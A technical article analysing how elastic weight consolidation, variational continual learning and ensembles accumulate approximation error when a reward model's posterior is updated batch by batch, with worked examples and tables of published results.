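L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θ*_A holds the parameters after task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for parameter i, the average squared slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that parameter. The larger Fᵢ is, the more the penalty grows as parameter i moves away from its value after task A.

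In an extended derivation, Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, traces the approximations that lead from Bayes' rule to this loss:

- A quadratic around θ*_A replaces the log posterior after task A.
- The number of examples N times the Fisher matrix, plus the precision of the prior, replaces the curvature. With the Fisher matrix that Huszár uses, this requires near-perfect predictions on task A.
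- Zeros replace the off-diagonal entries.
- The adjustable number λ replaces N, and the prior drops out.

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, zeroing the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix gives the same precision as the mean-field rule, so the example of length and detail applies to EWC unchanged.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their Fisher estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise confined to directions with zero Fisher information, which should have been harmless, lowered the score as much as noise shaped by the inverse of the Fisher diagonal. They concluded that EWC "under-estimates parameter uncertainty". However, the result suggests that the stored Gaussian over-estimated uncertainty in those directions, because it barely constrained parameters that affected the score.

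### Curvature that goes out of date

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a Laplace update can introduce error even when no correlations are lost. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by d, a single comparison contributes curvature σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) along d, where σ(d) is the predicted probability that the higher-reward answer is preferred. This curvature is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. The update computes it only once, at the current estimate. If the estimated gap later moves from 3 to 0, the stored value is too small by a factor of about 5.5, and the reverse move makes it too large by the same factor.

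Suppose a reward model has a flat prior over one unknown, the reward gap between two kinds of answer. The first kind wins 19 of 20 comparisons in one batch and 14 of 20 in another. The table compares an approximation fitted to both batches at once with sequential Laplace updates in each order.

| Procedure | Estimated gap | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One Laplace fit to all 40 comparisons | 1.55 | 0.42 |
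| 19 of 20 first, then 14 of 20 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| 14 of 20 first, then 19 of 20 | 1.49 | 0.37 |

At the joint estimate of 1.55, each batch carries 2.9 units of information. If the lopsided batch comes first, the gap is estimated at 2.94, where that batch's curvature is only 0.95, so the system gives it too little weight and reports too much uncertainty. In the other order, the system stores 4.2 units for the first batch and reports too little uncertainty. With one parameter there are no correlations to lose, so the whole discrepancy comes from replacing the first batch's likelihood with a quadratic expanded around the wrong point.

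In practice, the direction of the error may be less random. A reward head that starts near zero produces small reward gaps between answers at first, and curvature is highest when gaps are small. As training separates good answers from bad ones, the gaps widen and the curvature stored for early comparisons becomes too large, which makes the model overconfident. The problem is worse in a full network because later training also changes the features on which the old curvature depended.

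Ritter and colleagues tested the effect of outdated curvature by recomputing it for all earlier tasks at the latest parameters, which required access to the old data. On a sequence of five image datasets, average accuracy was 85.35% with recomputed curvature and 85.40% without it. Outdated curvature therefore made little difference to accuracy in this test, but similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar uncertainty. In the table, for example, all three fits have identical accuracy because they favour the same kind of answer, yet their standard deviations differ by up to 30%.

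### Different matrices under one name

EWC implementations also compute the Fisher matrix in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five versions. The exact version averages over the outcomes the model predicts, which for a Bradley-Terry comparison gives σ(1 − σ), the true curvature. The "empirical" version uses only the recorded outcome. At a reward gap of 3, it gives 0.0022 if the favoured answer won and 0.91 if it lost. These average to the exact value, 0.045, if the favoured answer loses as often as the model predicts. But if the reward model has fitted its training comparisons so closely that the favoured answer almost always wins, the stored information is about 20 times too small.

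A popular shortcut averages the gradients of a mini-batch before squaring them. If the gradients are independent with mean zero, they largely cancel, and the result is 128 times too small for a mini-batch of 128. Van de Ven found that this version needed λ to be orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. With λ tuned separately for each version, all five reached about 99% accuracy on a sequence of digit tasks. On the harder Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten image classes into five tasks, the exact version reached 84.9%, the empirical one 83.3% and unprotected training 69.5%. The study measured accuracy and training time, so it does not show which version gave the best uncertainty estimates.

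Recent changes to EWC reduce forgetting by departing further from Bayes' rule. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, observe that the empirical Fisher almost vanishes for confident, correct predictions, so EWC barely protects them. They reverse the signs of the network's raw outputs before computing the Fisher. For a correctly predicted comparison with a reward gap of 3, their method would store a value of 0.91. This value cannot be the comparison's Fisher information, because the curvature of a Bradley-Terry comparison never exceeds 0.25.

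*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) removes the penalty's dependence on the size of the loss gradient. If the reward gap is the output, every comparison then gets a weight close to 1, however well the model predicts it. The change raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07). Wiest derives the penalty from what training should preserve and does not present it as curvature. It may well be the better penalty, but its inverse is not a posterior variance.

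### A penalty strength set by hand

Bayes' rule sets λ to the number of examples if F is an average over examples, and to 1 if F is a sum. In practice, developers choose the value that gives the best validation results. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for their Atari experiments, and *Fishers for Free* (2025) notes that the right λ is unknown when training EWC from scratch and "must be tuned regardless".

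Tuning λ can correct an error that has the same proportion in every direction, such as the one from averaging mini-batches, but it cannot restore lost correlations. In the example of length and detail, the stored precision after ten batches is 11 in every direction, while the exact values are 20 for the sum of the two weights and 2 for their contrast. Multiplying the stored precision by 1.8 would correct it for the sum, but the contrast would need a factor of 0.18. The scores of ordinary answers depend mainly on the sum, so tuning on them would tend to favour a larger λ. With λ at 1.8, the stated precision of the contrast would be ten times too high.

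Ritter and colleagues apply λ to each new curvature matrix instead of the whole penalty, because otherwise the factor would compound with each update. With that compounding and λ = 3, the first batch would count almost 20,000 times after ten updates. They treat 1 as the natural value of λ and take any other best value as a sign that the approximate posterior is too wide or too narrow. On a long sequence of digit tasks the best value was 3, so they infer that their posteriors were too wide, especially the diagonal ones. Huszár warns that Laplace approximations with finite data tend to be too narrow. Tuned values of λ are weak evidence either way, because λ also sets the trade-off between learning new tasks and retaining old ones.

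*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* recovers a form of EWC as a limiting case of variational updating. It interprets a large λ as tempering, which means deliberately sharpening the posterior because sharper posteriors often predict better. Unlike most papers in this literature, it reports calibration as well as accuracy. If the tempering interpretation is right, a tuned precision reflects what improved results on the validation set and is not a sound basis for deciding when to defer to a person.

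### Counting early data more than once

The EWC loss above covers two tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed handling a third task by adding a separate penalty for moving away from each earlier solution. Huszár objected that task B's solution was already found with a penalty for moving away from task A's solution, so using both penalties counts task A's data twice.

The simplest case shows how large the bias can become. Let each batch give an equally informative estimate x₁, x₂, x₃, … of a single parameter, with a flat prior. Exact updating takes their average. With separate penalties, training on the third batch minimises

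(θ − x₃)² + (θ − θ₁)² + (θ − θ₂)²,

where θ₁ = x₁ and θ₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 are the earlier solutions. The minimum gives the three batches weights of 50%, 17% and 33% instead of a third each. Continuing the calculation, batch k ends up with a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), apart from the latest batch, which has a weight of 1/t. The first batch therefore keeps half the total weight forever.

After a hundred batches, the summed penalties imply a standard deviation one tenth as large as that of a single batch, but the estimate's typical error is 0.54 times that of a single batch and hardly shrinks with more batches. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true value about 28% of the time, even though every likelihood is Gaussian and no correlation is lost.

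Huszár's correction applies the Laplace approximation recursively, which leaves a single penalty centred on the latest solution and weighted by the sum of all the earlier Fisher matrices. In the example, this restores equal weights. He also notes that tuning λ separately for each task could offset the bias, so it might never show up in experiments with automatic tuning.

Huszár (2018) published the criticism in a journal as *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) answered in *Reply to Huszár* that the penalty is "empirically valid". Ritter and colleagues cite this reply and describe EWC as continuing to add a penalty for every task. They object that the result does not approximate the posterior.

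Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, adopted the single penalty in a method that they named online EWC. It stores one set of parameters and one running Fisher matrix,

F*ₜ = γF*ₜ₋₁ + Fₜ,

where γ is a forgetting factor. They acknowledge that the old Fisher matrices should be recomputed at each new solution, but consider this too expensive. They also rescale each task's Fisher matrix so that every task counts equally. That may be sensible for remembering games, but in a reward model a batch of 50 comparisons would then add as much precision as a batch of 5,000.

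The accuracy evidence mostly supports the reply. Schwarz and colleagues trained networks on 50 alphabets in turn and found no significant difference between separate penalties and online EWC in how well the networks retained the first alphabet. After one pass, average accuracy over all the alphabets was 67.3% with separate penalties and 70.0% with online EWC, a gap smaller than the variation between task orders. In a small network trained on scrambled digits, separate penalties preserved the first task better, as Huszár's argument predicts. Separate penalties remain in use, and *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) writes EWC as a sum over past tasks. But Huszár's objection concerns the posterior, which neither accuracy nor game scores can test.

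### Keeping more of the curvature

Ritter and colleagues replaced the diagonal approximation with a Kronecker-factored one, which approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the full curvature matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million. The approximation includes correlations between weights in the same layer but ignores those between layers.

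The main test used a sequence of 50 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The Kronecker-factored version kept average accuracy above 90% across all 50 tasks, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data at once. The diagonal version did markedly worse. On the sequence of five image datasets, the Kronecker-factored version averaged 85.4% and the diagonal version 82.7%. Switching between one penalty and separate penalties changed either figure by less than 0.3 points, so on these tasks the choice of curvature approximation mattered far more than the double counting.

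In *On Sequential Maximum a Posteriori Inference for Continual Learning*, Zhu and Kuruoğlu (2024) computed the full matrix of second derivatives. To make this feasible on images, they froze a pretrained network and trained only a final layer on its 64 or 512 features, much like a reward model with a linear head. They also tried training a second neural network to approximate the old loss from points sampled around the current solution. The table gives the final average accuracy in percent, with EWC in Huszár's single-penalty form.

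| Task sequence | All data at once | Full curvature | Neural approximation | EWC | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ten classes | 95.1 | 92.5 | 77.5 | 73.4 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10 images, ten classes | 76.3 | 61.3 | 40.3 | 31.9 | 19.0 |
| Digits, odd or even | 93.4 | 91.0 | 89.9 | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| Images, vehicle or animal | 96.6 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 89.6 |

On CIFAR-10, full curvature recovers about three quarters of the accuracy that unprotected training loses, and EWC recovers less than a quarter. The 15 points that full curvature fails to recover cannot come from lost correlations. The likely causes are the quadratic approximation, which is measured at one point, and imperfect optimisation. Results on a small flower dataset support the first explanation. In a model with four input features, the neural approximation reached 93.3%, compared with 66.7% for full curvature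 and 96.7% for training on all the data, though the test set had only 30 flowers. With hundreds of features, sampling points around the solution becomes inefficient, and the neural approximation loses its advantage.

The methods differ much less on the two binary sequences, which are the closest to preference data. A developer who looked only at accuracy on such tasks might reasonably choose the diagonal approximation. Zhu and Kuruoğlu measured only accuracy, as did Ritter and colleagues. Both groups also predicted with the single most probable set of parameters, so even a badly wrong posterior width could affect their results only through later training.

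### Fine-tuned language models

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) apply the same tools to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a language model's weights W and trains a small correction, the product BA of two thin matrices. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, they fit a Laplace approximation to A and B before fine-tuning, using data that stand in for the original training set, and then penalise changes to A and B while a Llama model learns mathematical reasoning. They compare diagonal curvature with two Kronecker-factored forms, one of which includes interactions between A and B. The penalty gave a better trade-off between learning mathematics and retaining earlier abilities than the baselines without curvature. They measured both as accuracy, over a single update from the pretrained model.

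LoRA also gives an extreme example of how curvature measured at one point can mislead. The matrix B starts at zero, so changing A initially has no effect on the output, and the Fisher information for A is exactly zero. A penalty computed at the start therefore does not constrain A, even though A affects the output as soon as B changes.

Laplace-LoRA, one of the methods in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), instead fits the Gaussian after fine-tuning, to express uncertainty about the new task. It adds the precision of a prior to the Fisher matrix and inverts the sum, but doesn't pass the result on to another batch. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) points out that the trained model is the peak of the posterior only if training included the prior, a condition this procedure may not meet. Adding the paper's estimated prior to the training loss improved calibration. When training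 omitted the prior, a standard method for choosing the prior's precision picked values orders of magnitude lower.

In sequential updating, the stored posterior from one update is the prior for the next, so every training run must include it at full strength. Developers would violate this condition at every update if they fine-tuned the reward model in the usual way on each new batch and fitted a Laplace approximation only afterwards.

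## Variational continual learning

Variational continual learning (VCL) searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the product of the old posterior and the new likelihood. This chooses the mean and the width together, whereas a Laplace update finds the best parameters first and then measures the width. The survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) uses VCL to represent the variational approach as a whole.

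### The objective

At batch t, VCL picks the distribution q that maximises

E_q[log p(Dₜ | θ)] − KL(q ‖ qₜ₋₁).

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the new comparisons when θ is drawn from q, so it favours distributions that fit the new data. The second term charges for moving away from the old approximate posterior. In the mean-field Gaussian family that Nguyen and colleagues used, the charge is a sum over parameters of

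½ · [(m − m₀)²/s₀² + s²/s₀² − 1 − log(s²/s₀²)],

where m and s are a parameter's new mean and standard deviation, and m₀ and s₀ are the old ones. Moving a mean by one old standard deviation costs 0.5. If earlier updates have made s₀ three times too small, the same move costs 4.5. This is how a past error in the width becomes an error in the mean.

At the optimum, each parameter's new precision is its old precision plus the curvature of the new batch's negative log-likelihood, averaged over q. For a Bradley-Terry comparison with a reward gap of 3, the curvature averaged over a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 is 0.060, compared with the Laplace value of 0.045. At a gap of 0, it is 0.21 instead of 0.25. If the estimate later moves from one gap to the other, the stored curvature is wrong by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 5.5, though this advantage shrinks as the posterior narrows.

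### Where one update goes wrong

Minimizing KL(q ‖ p) tends to make q narrower than the target p. The divergence averages log(q/p) over q, so a region where q has no mass adds nothing, however much mass p has there, while mass that q puts where p is tiny increases the divergence a lot. For two Gaussian parameters with a posterior correlation of ρ, the closest independent Gaussian has variances that are only 1 − ρ² times the correct ones, or 19% if ρ is 0.9. Minimizing KL(p ‖ q) instead gives moment matching, which did little better in the example of length and detail once the projection was repeated.

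A target with two equal peaks poses a similar problem. A Gaussian that covers only one of them has a KL divergence of about log 2, or 0.69, however far apart they are, whereas a Gaussian wide enough to cover both fits worse and worse as they separate. VCL will therefore settle on one peak. If a later batch favours the other, this barely affects the likelihood term, because q almost never produces parameters from there. (Some peaks are harmless to miss: swapping two hidden units, with all their weights, gives different parameters but the same predictions.)

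For a neural network, the average log-likelihood has no closed form, so training estimates it by averaging over parameters sampled as m + s·z, where z is standard Gaussian noise. This adds sampling noise, which partly cancels over many updates.

Stopping the optimisation early does more lasting damage, because if training starts from the old posterior, an early stop leaves the new one too close to it, and the error has the same sign at every batch. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* trained some of its models for 1,500 passes through each task's data, without early stopping. It cites *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) for the finding that convergence is crucial. The 2019 paper kept the mean-field family and still improved VCL's results on two standard digit benchmarks, so the family alone cannot explain the original losses.

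Networks with hidden units also suffer from pruning. The KL term pulls the weights entering an unneeded unit back to their wide prior, where they add noise to the unit's output. To suppress the noise, training makes the unit's bias negative, with a small variance, and the unit switches off. This does little harm in a single fit. In sequential updating, however, the narrow distribution over the bias becomes part of the next prior, so switching the unit back on incurs a large KL penalty even if the unit would help fit new data. The network gradually loses capacity because of a confidence in the bias that no data supported. A reward model that trains only a linear head on frozen features avoids this problem because it trains no hidden units.

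One remedy for pruning is to add FiLM layers, which give each task its own scale and shift for every hidden unit. The KL term doesn't penalize these parameters, so training can switch a unit off for one task without fixing the value of its shared bias. In *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, FiLM layers improved accuracy by over 10% on average for variational methods but by only 2.2% for online EWC, as expected if they mainly counteract pruning. However, they require a task label for every input, which a stream of mixed user comparisons doesn't have.

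### Tempering and the route back to EWC

Untempered VCL often fits new tasks poorly. Generalized VCL multiplies the KL term by a factor β between 0 and 1, which has the same effect on the optimum as counting every new example 1/β times. The precision update becomes

Λₜ = Λₜ₋₁ + (1/β) · H̄ₜ,

where H̄ₜ is the batch's curvature averaged over q.

As β approaches zero, the precision grows without limit and q shrinks to a point, so the average curvature becomes the curvature at the mean. The penalty on moving the mean stays finite, because the objective multiplies the stored precision by β:

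β · Λₜ₋₁ = β · Λ₀ + H̄₁ + … + H̄ₜ₋₁.

The prior's contribution vanishes in the limit, leaving the quadratic penalty of online EWC with a strength of 1, provided that all batches have the same size. With a mean-field family, the limit also reproduces EWC's diagonal approximation. β therefore interpolates between VCL and online EWC by setting how wide a region the curvature is averaged over.

The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last task. The character tasks have only 16 training examples per class, and the mixed sequence combines eight image datasets.

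| Task sequence | VCL | Generalized VCL | Online EWC | Generalized VCL with FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar character tasks | 78.4 | 88.9 | 73.4 | 90.9 |
| Dissimilar character tasks | 45.8 | 64.4 | 56.4 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR images, six tasks | 44.2 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 80.0 |
| Mixed image datasets | 26.9 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 80.0 |

Tempering helps in every case, but generalized VCL still does worse than online EWC on the last two sequences, even though it reduces to online EWC as β → 0. The likely cause is that optimisation is difficult at small β. In a toy logistic regression with three parameters, training took 1.7 minutes with β = 1 and 17 minutes with β = 0.0001, and shorter runs at the smallest β ended at completely different values. Since this happens with only three parameters, training a full network probably never gets close to the online EWC solution.

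Tempering also narrows the posterior. With the values of β that worked best, 0.05 to 0.2, each example counts 5 to 20 times, so once the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviations are 2.2 to 4.5 times smaller than the same approximation would give without tempering. Every batch gets the same factor, so the distortion does not compound and early data keep their correct relative weight. For a Gaussian posterior, a developer can undo the distortion by multiplying the covariance by 1/β before using it to defer cases or mark down rewards, though this does not restore the width lost to the mean-field approximation.

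Calibration measurements may not reveal the distortion, because predictions on familiar tasks can be well calibrated even when the posterior counts the data several times. For example, on the mixed image sequence, generalized VCL with FiLM layers had an ECE of 0.32%, compared with 1.69% for HAT, a method that reserves parts of the network for each task.

### Temporal-difference VCL

*Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2024) is the most direct test of whether VCL's errors compound. It argues that VCL depends too heavily on the latest posterior, because the error in a single poor estimate carries over in full to the next update.

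Their remedy uses the fact that Bayes' rule offers several routes to the same posterior. One can start from the posterior after t − 1 batches and add Dₜ, or start one batch earlier and add both Dₜ₋₁ and Dₜ. With exact posteriors all routes agree, but with approximate ones each starts from a different accumulated error. Averaging the KL objectives of the first n routes gives the n-step objective:

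E_q[Σ ((n − i)/n) · log p(Dₜ₋ᵢ | θ)] − (1/n) · Σ KL(q ‖ qₜ₋ₖ),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1 and k from 1 to n. With n = 3, the newest batch has full weight, the one before it appears in two of the three routes and gets a weight of 2/3, and the one before that gets 1/3. Setting n = 1 gives VCL. A second version, TD(λ)-VCL, gives the routes weights proportional to 1, λ, λ² and so on, to favour recent posteriors. (This λ is unrelated to EWC's.) The name comes from temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that also builds new estimates from earlier ones.

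The log-scale identity for accumulated error makes the dilution precise. Minimising an average of KL divergences is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the geometric mean of the targets, so their errors average on the log scale. If Eₜ is the accumulated error and eₜ the step error, then, up to a constant,

Eₜ = eₜ + (Eₜ₋₁ + … + Eₜ₋ₙ)/n.

In VCL, the error from a single bad step keeps a weight of one forever. Under the n-step rule, its weight starts at one and settles at 2/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for n = 5. This calculation assumes that the n most recent batches are all available in full.

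Systematic errors are harder to dilute. In the example of length and detail, each n-step update processes the equivalent of (n + 1)/2 batches, so the mean-field projection drops (n + 1)/2 times as much correlation, which exactly cancels the dilution. Once t reaches n, the stated precision along the contrast is the same as under VCL, so the new objective does not correct the stated uncertainty in this example. It may improve the estimate, but for any fixed n the typical error still shrinks only like t^(−0.1).

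Melo and colleagues present their objective as equivalent to VCL's. Their proof replaces qₜ₋₁ with the normalised product of qₜ₋₂ and the likelihood of Dₜ₋₁, but these are equal only if the step error at t − 1 is zero. In that case there would be no error to dilute, so their objective can help only because it differs from VCL's.

The main test, PermutedMNIST-Hard, is a sequence of ten tasks with scrambled images of digits. All tasks share one output layer, and a method may store only 200 examples from each of the two previous tasks. CIFAR100-10 divides 100 image classes into ten tasks and allows 200 stored examples per task. The table gives average accuracy over all ten tasks after the last one.

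| Method | PermutedMNIST-Hard | CIFAR100-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, new task only | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary training with stored examples | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| VCL | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| VCL with a core set | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| n-step VCL | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| TD(λ)-VCL | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The differences between TD(λ)-VCL and VCL are much larger than the variation between random seeds. On the scrambled digits, TD(λ)-VCL's lead grows from 2 percentage points after two tasks to 11 after ten, as expected if errors compound. On CIFAR100-10, its lead is 2 points after two tasks, 6 after eight and 5 after ten. VCL's average accuracy there rises from 0.60 after five tasks to 0.66 after ten, so later learning more than offsets the effect on accuracy of any errors it accumulates.

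### Better posteriors or more replay?

The new objective also reuses old data, which VCL does not. Replay alone kept an ordinary network accurate throughout the original version of the scrambled-digit sequence when Melo and colleagues stored 200 examples from every earlier task. Its accuracy fell below 60% when they stored examples from only two past tasks.

VCL with a core set is an imperfect control for TD-VCL because the two methods use stored examples differently. Nguyen and colleagues keep the core set out of the posterior that they pass on. They fit the model to the core set in a separate step just before prediction and then discard the result, so an example influences later updates only after it leaves the core set. TD-VCL includes the stored examples in the posterior that it passes on. The gap between 0.81 and 0.89 could therefore come from better use of the same examples, from averaging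 several posteriors, or from both.

The appendices vary n, λ and β but contain no experiment that separates these explanations. The closest evidence comes from varying n on PermutedMNIST-Hard, where the n-step version improved up to n = 5 and then levelled off or became slightly worse. Only two past tasks are stored, so going from n = 3 to n = 5 adds older posteriors but no data, and the older posteriors may themselves help. But this change also increases the weights of the stored tasks from 2/3 and 1/3 to 4/5 and 3/5, and the data that should connect the oldest posteriors to the present are missing. A cleaner test would start each update from a single older posterior, qₜ₋ₙ, and use the same stored examples. Melo and colleagues define this target but do not test it on its own.

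The VCL baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. Training stops after five epochs without improvement, far sooner than in the long runs that *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* describes as necessary. The experiments don't include a batch approximation, which would show how much accuracy is lost by updating sequentially.

The experiments measure accuracy but not calibration, and the tuning makes the posteriors hard to interpret as uncertainty. On TinyImageNet-10, a harder image sequence, TD(λ)-VCL reached an accuracy of 0.56 and VCL 0.51, but the β chosen for TD(λ)-VCL was 10⁻⁹, which makes the posterior practically a single point. The experiments are good evidence that VCL forgets more than it has to, but they do not show whether accumulated approximation error is the reason.

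### Mixtures and updates on outputs

If the restricted family causes the step errors, a richer family should reduce them. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (Zhu, Hao and Kuruoğlu, 2025) compares one Gaussian with a mixture of three, which can cover several peaks, though each component is still mean-field.

A function-space method measures the KL divergence between distributions over the network's outputs at selected inputs, rather than over its weights, so the weights can change freely as long as those outputs do not. For a reward model, these outputs would be the scores of stored answers. The method still stores a mean-field distribution over the weights and converts it to a distribution over outputs using a linear approximation of the network. It also ignores correlations between outputs at different inputs, which matter for reward models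 because correlated errors in two rewards largely cancel when the rewards are compared.

The third choice is whether to use each posterior as the next prior. The alternative is to keep the original prior and fit the new data together with 256 stored examples from each earlier task, which stand in for the old likelihoods. Each fit starts afresh, so approximation error does not carry over from earlier steps, but only a small sample represents each old batch. The table gives final accuracy in percent on two CIFAR-10 sequences, with features from a frozen pretrained network.

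| Method | Ten classes: Gaussian | Ten classes: mixture | Vehicle or animal: Gaussian | Vehicle or animal: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior passed on, weights | 19.0 | 19.0 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Posterior passed on, outputs | 52.6 | 53.8 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Original prior kept, weights | 64.3 | 64.7 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Original prior kept, outputs | 66.1 | 65.8 | 95.5 | 95.7 |

The mixture changes accuracy by at most 1.2 points here, but on a sequence of skin images it lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 40.9% for the function-space method that passes on its posterior. These results are weak evidence against richer families, because three mean-field components restore few of the lost correlations. A full covariance matrix would be a fairer test.

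The much larger gains in the ten-class column come with stored data, which every row except the first uses. The two function-space rows give the fairest comparison, since both store 256 examples per task. Passing the posterior on with a single Gaussian loses 13.5 points on the ten-class sequence but gains 0.9 points on the binary sequence, which is closer to preference data. The ten-class loss is consistent with accumulated error, but the methods also use the stored examples differently. The recursive one needs only the inputs, while the other also trains on the labels again.

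Without pretrained features, standard VCL scored 10.2% on a ten-class digit sequence, below the 19.9% of unprotected training. Unprotected training learns the last two digits, so VCL seems to have failed both to retain old tasks and to learn new ones. Low final accuracy therefore does not by itself measure VCL's accumulated error.

*Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) puts richer posterior families and replay in a single framework. Its objective adds a correction computed on data to the KL term, and using a Gaussian family without the correction gives VCL. A more flexible posterior, such as a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, needs less correction. When the network is too large for such a matrix, replaying stored comparisons is the practical way to correct the error.

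## Ensembles updated on new preference data

An ensemble stores only K sets of parameters, whereas Laplace and variational methods store a formula for the posterior density. The mean of the K models' predicted rewards is the reward estimate, and their standard deviation is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant way to quantify reward uncertainty in RLHF.

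### When disagreement equals posterior width

Disagreement has the right size if the members are samples from the posterior. In a simple model, ordinary training can produce such samples. Let one unknown weight θ have the prior N(0, 1), and let each batch give an estimate of θ with a noise variance of 1. After t batches the exact posterior variance is 1/(1 + t). Now draw a separate anchor from the prior for each member, and add fresh noise of variance 1 to each member's copy of every batch estimate. Fit each member by least squares, with a penalty for moving away from its anchor:

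θₖ = (anchor of member k + sum of its t noisy estimates) / (1 + t).

The anchors contribute 1/(1 + t)² to the variance across members, and the added noise contributes t/(1 + t)². These sum to exactly the posterior variance, 1/(1 + t).

Preference labels are binary, so developers who want the second ingredient use bootstrapped data instead of added noise. Each member trains on its own resample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, which on average leaves out about 37% of them. Many developers skip the resampling. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes learning an ensemble as standard practice in many of its baselines, and trains every member on the same data. In the simple model, anchors alone give a standard deviation of 1/(1 + t), which after 100 batches is 0.0099, a tenth of the correct value.

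Without anchors or separate data, every ensemble member would reach the same least-squares solution and the spread would be zero. Linear reward heads on shared frozen features would also agree if training converged to a unique solution. Larger networks keep some disagreement because different initializations lead to different solutions, but the size of that disagreement isn't guaranteed to reflect the posterior's width. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports abnormally low epistemic uncertainty in several classifiers when training data were scarce, which is when it should be highest.

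Sequential updating also needs a prior density to multiply by the new likelihood, and K ensemble members do not provide one. A Gaussian fitted to five members of a 512-parameter head has variance in four directions and none in the other 508, so Bayes' rule could never move the estimate in those directions. In practice, developers choose which data the members train on next and which parameters they start from, instead of carrying a prior forward.

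### Retraining on everything

The safest choice is to fit new members, from fresh random starts, to all the comparisons so far. This is a batch approximation. It still has too few members and imperfect optimisation, but none of that error enters the next update. (A poor ensemble may choose less useful comparisons, which slows learning without corrupting the fit.)

Refitting on all the data so far means that update t processes t batches, which is the main reason Zhou and Biyik's ensemble was slower than their filter. A hundred updates process 5,050 batches in total, instead of 100 if each batch were processed once. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) refit one of their baselines after every 400 batches of 64 choices. They note that shorter intervals would improve the baseline but become "computationally onerous".

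Leaving out old comparisons can worsen results even when no approximation error passes between updates. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF in which a larger reward model replaced human judges. They trained the reward model afresh each round, from the same pretrained network. Using all the comparisons from every round gave the best results. A fixed-size sample from all rounds came second, slightly better than the latest round alone.

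Averaging the rewards of the models from successive rounds brought no significant gain over the latest model when the reward models had 70 million parameters, though it helped more at 160 million. The spread of such an ensemble's rewards would be hard to interpret because its members were trained on answers from different versions of the language model.

### Continuing on new data only

Asghari and colleagues avoid refits in their main method. Their reward model adds an ensemble of 100 pairs of small networks to a nine-billion-parameter language model. Each pair is one member of the ensemble. It has one network with fixed random weights and one trainable network, and its reward is the sum of their outputs. For each prompt, the system generates sixteen answers and requests a choice between the two whose preference probability varies most across the 100 members. After every 64 choices, it updates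 each trainable network on those choices.

Here the gradient update replaces a full fit, and the current parameters are the only record of older comparisons, so errors can carry over. In the one-weight model, suppose each update moves every member 5% of the way toward the new batch's estimate. If all members receive the same estimate, the gap between any two of them shrinks by 5% per batch regardless of the data, while the ensemble's average keeps fluctuating with the noise in recent batches. The table gives the results after 100 batches for a large ensemble whose members start as draws from the prior.

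| Update rule | Data for each member | Spread | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit on all batches | Identical | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |
| Refit on all batches | Separate noise | 0.0995 | 0.0995 |
| New batch only, 5% steps | Identical | 0.0059 | 0.16 |
| New batch only, 5% steps | Separate noise | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the third row, the error is 27 times the spread, and the ratio grows with each further batch. Separate noise fixes this. The error in the last row is larger than exact updating would give, but the ensemble's spread correctly reflects the size of that error.

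The fixed networks in Asghari and colleagues' design are randomised prior functions. On familiar answers, each trainable network learns to cancel the arbitrary output of its fixed partner, so the ensemble members agree. They have not learned to do this on unfamiliar kinds of answer, so they disagree, as they should. But all the members train on the same choices, so the priors supply only the anchors' share of the spread. The system also keeps training the shared language model, together with a separate head that gives the main reward estimate. This changes the features that the fixed networks receive for the same answer, and so changes the prior they define.

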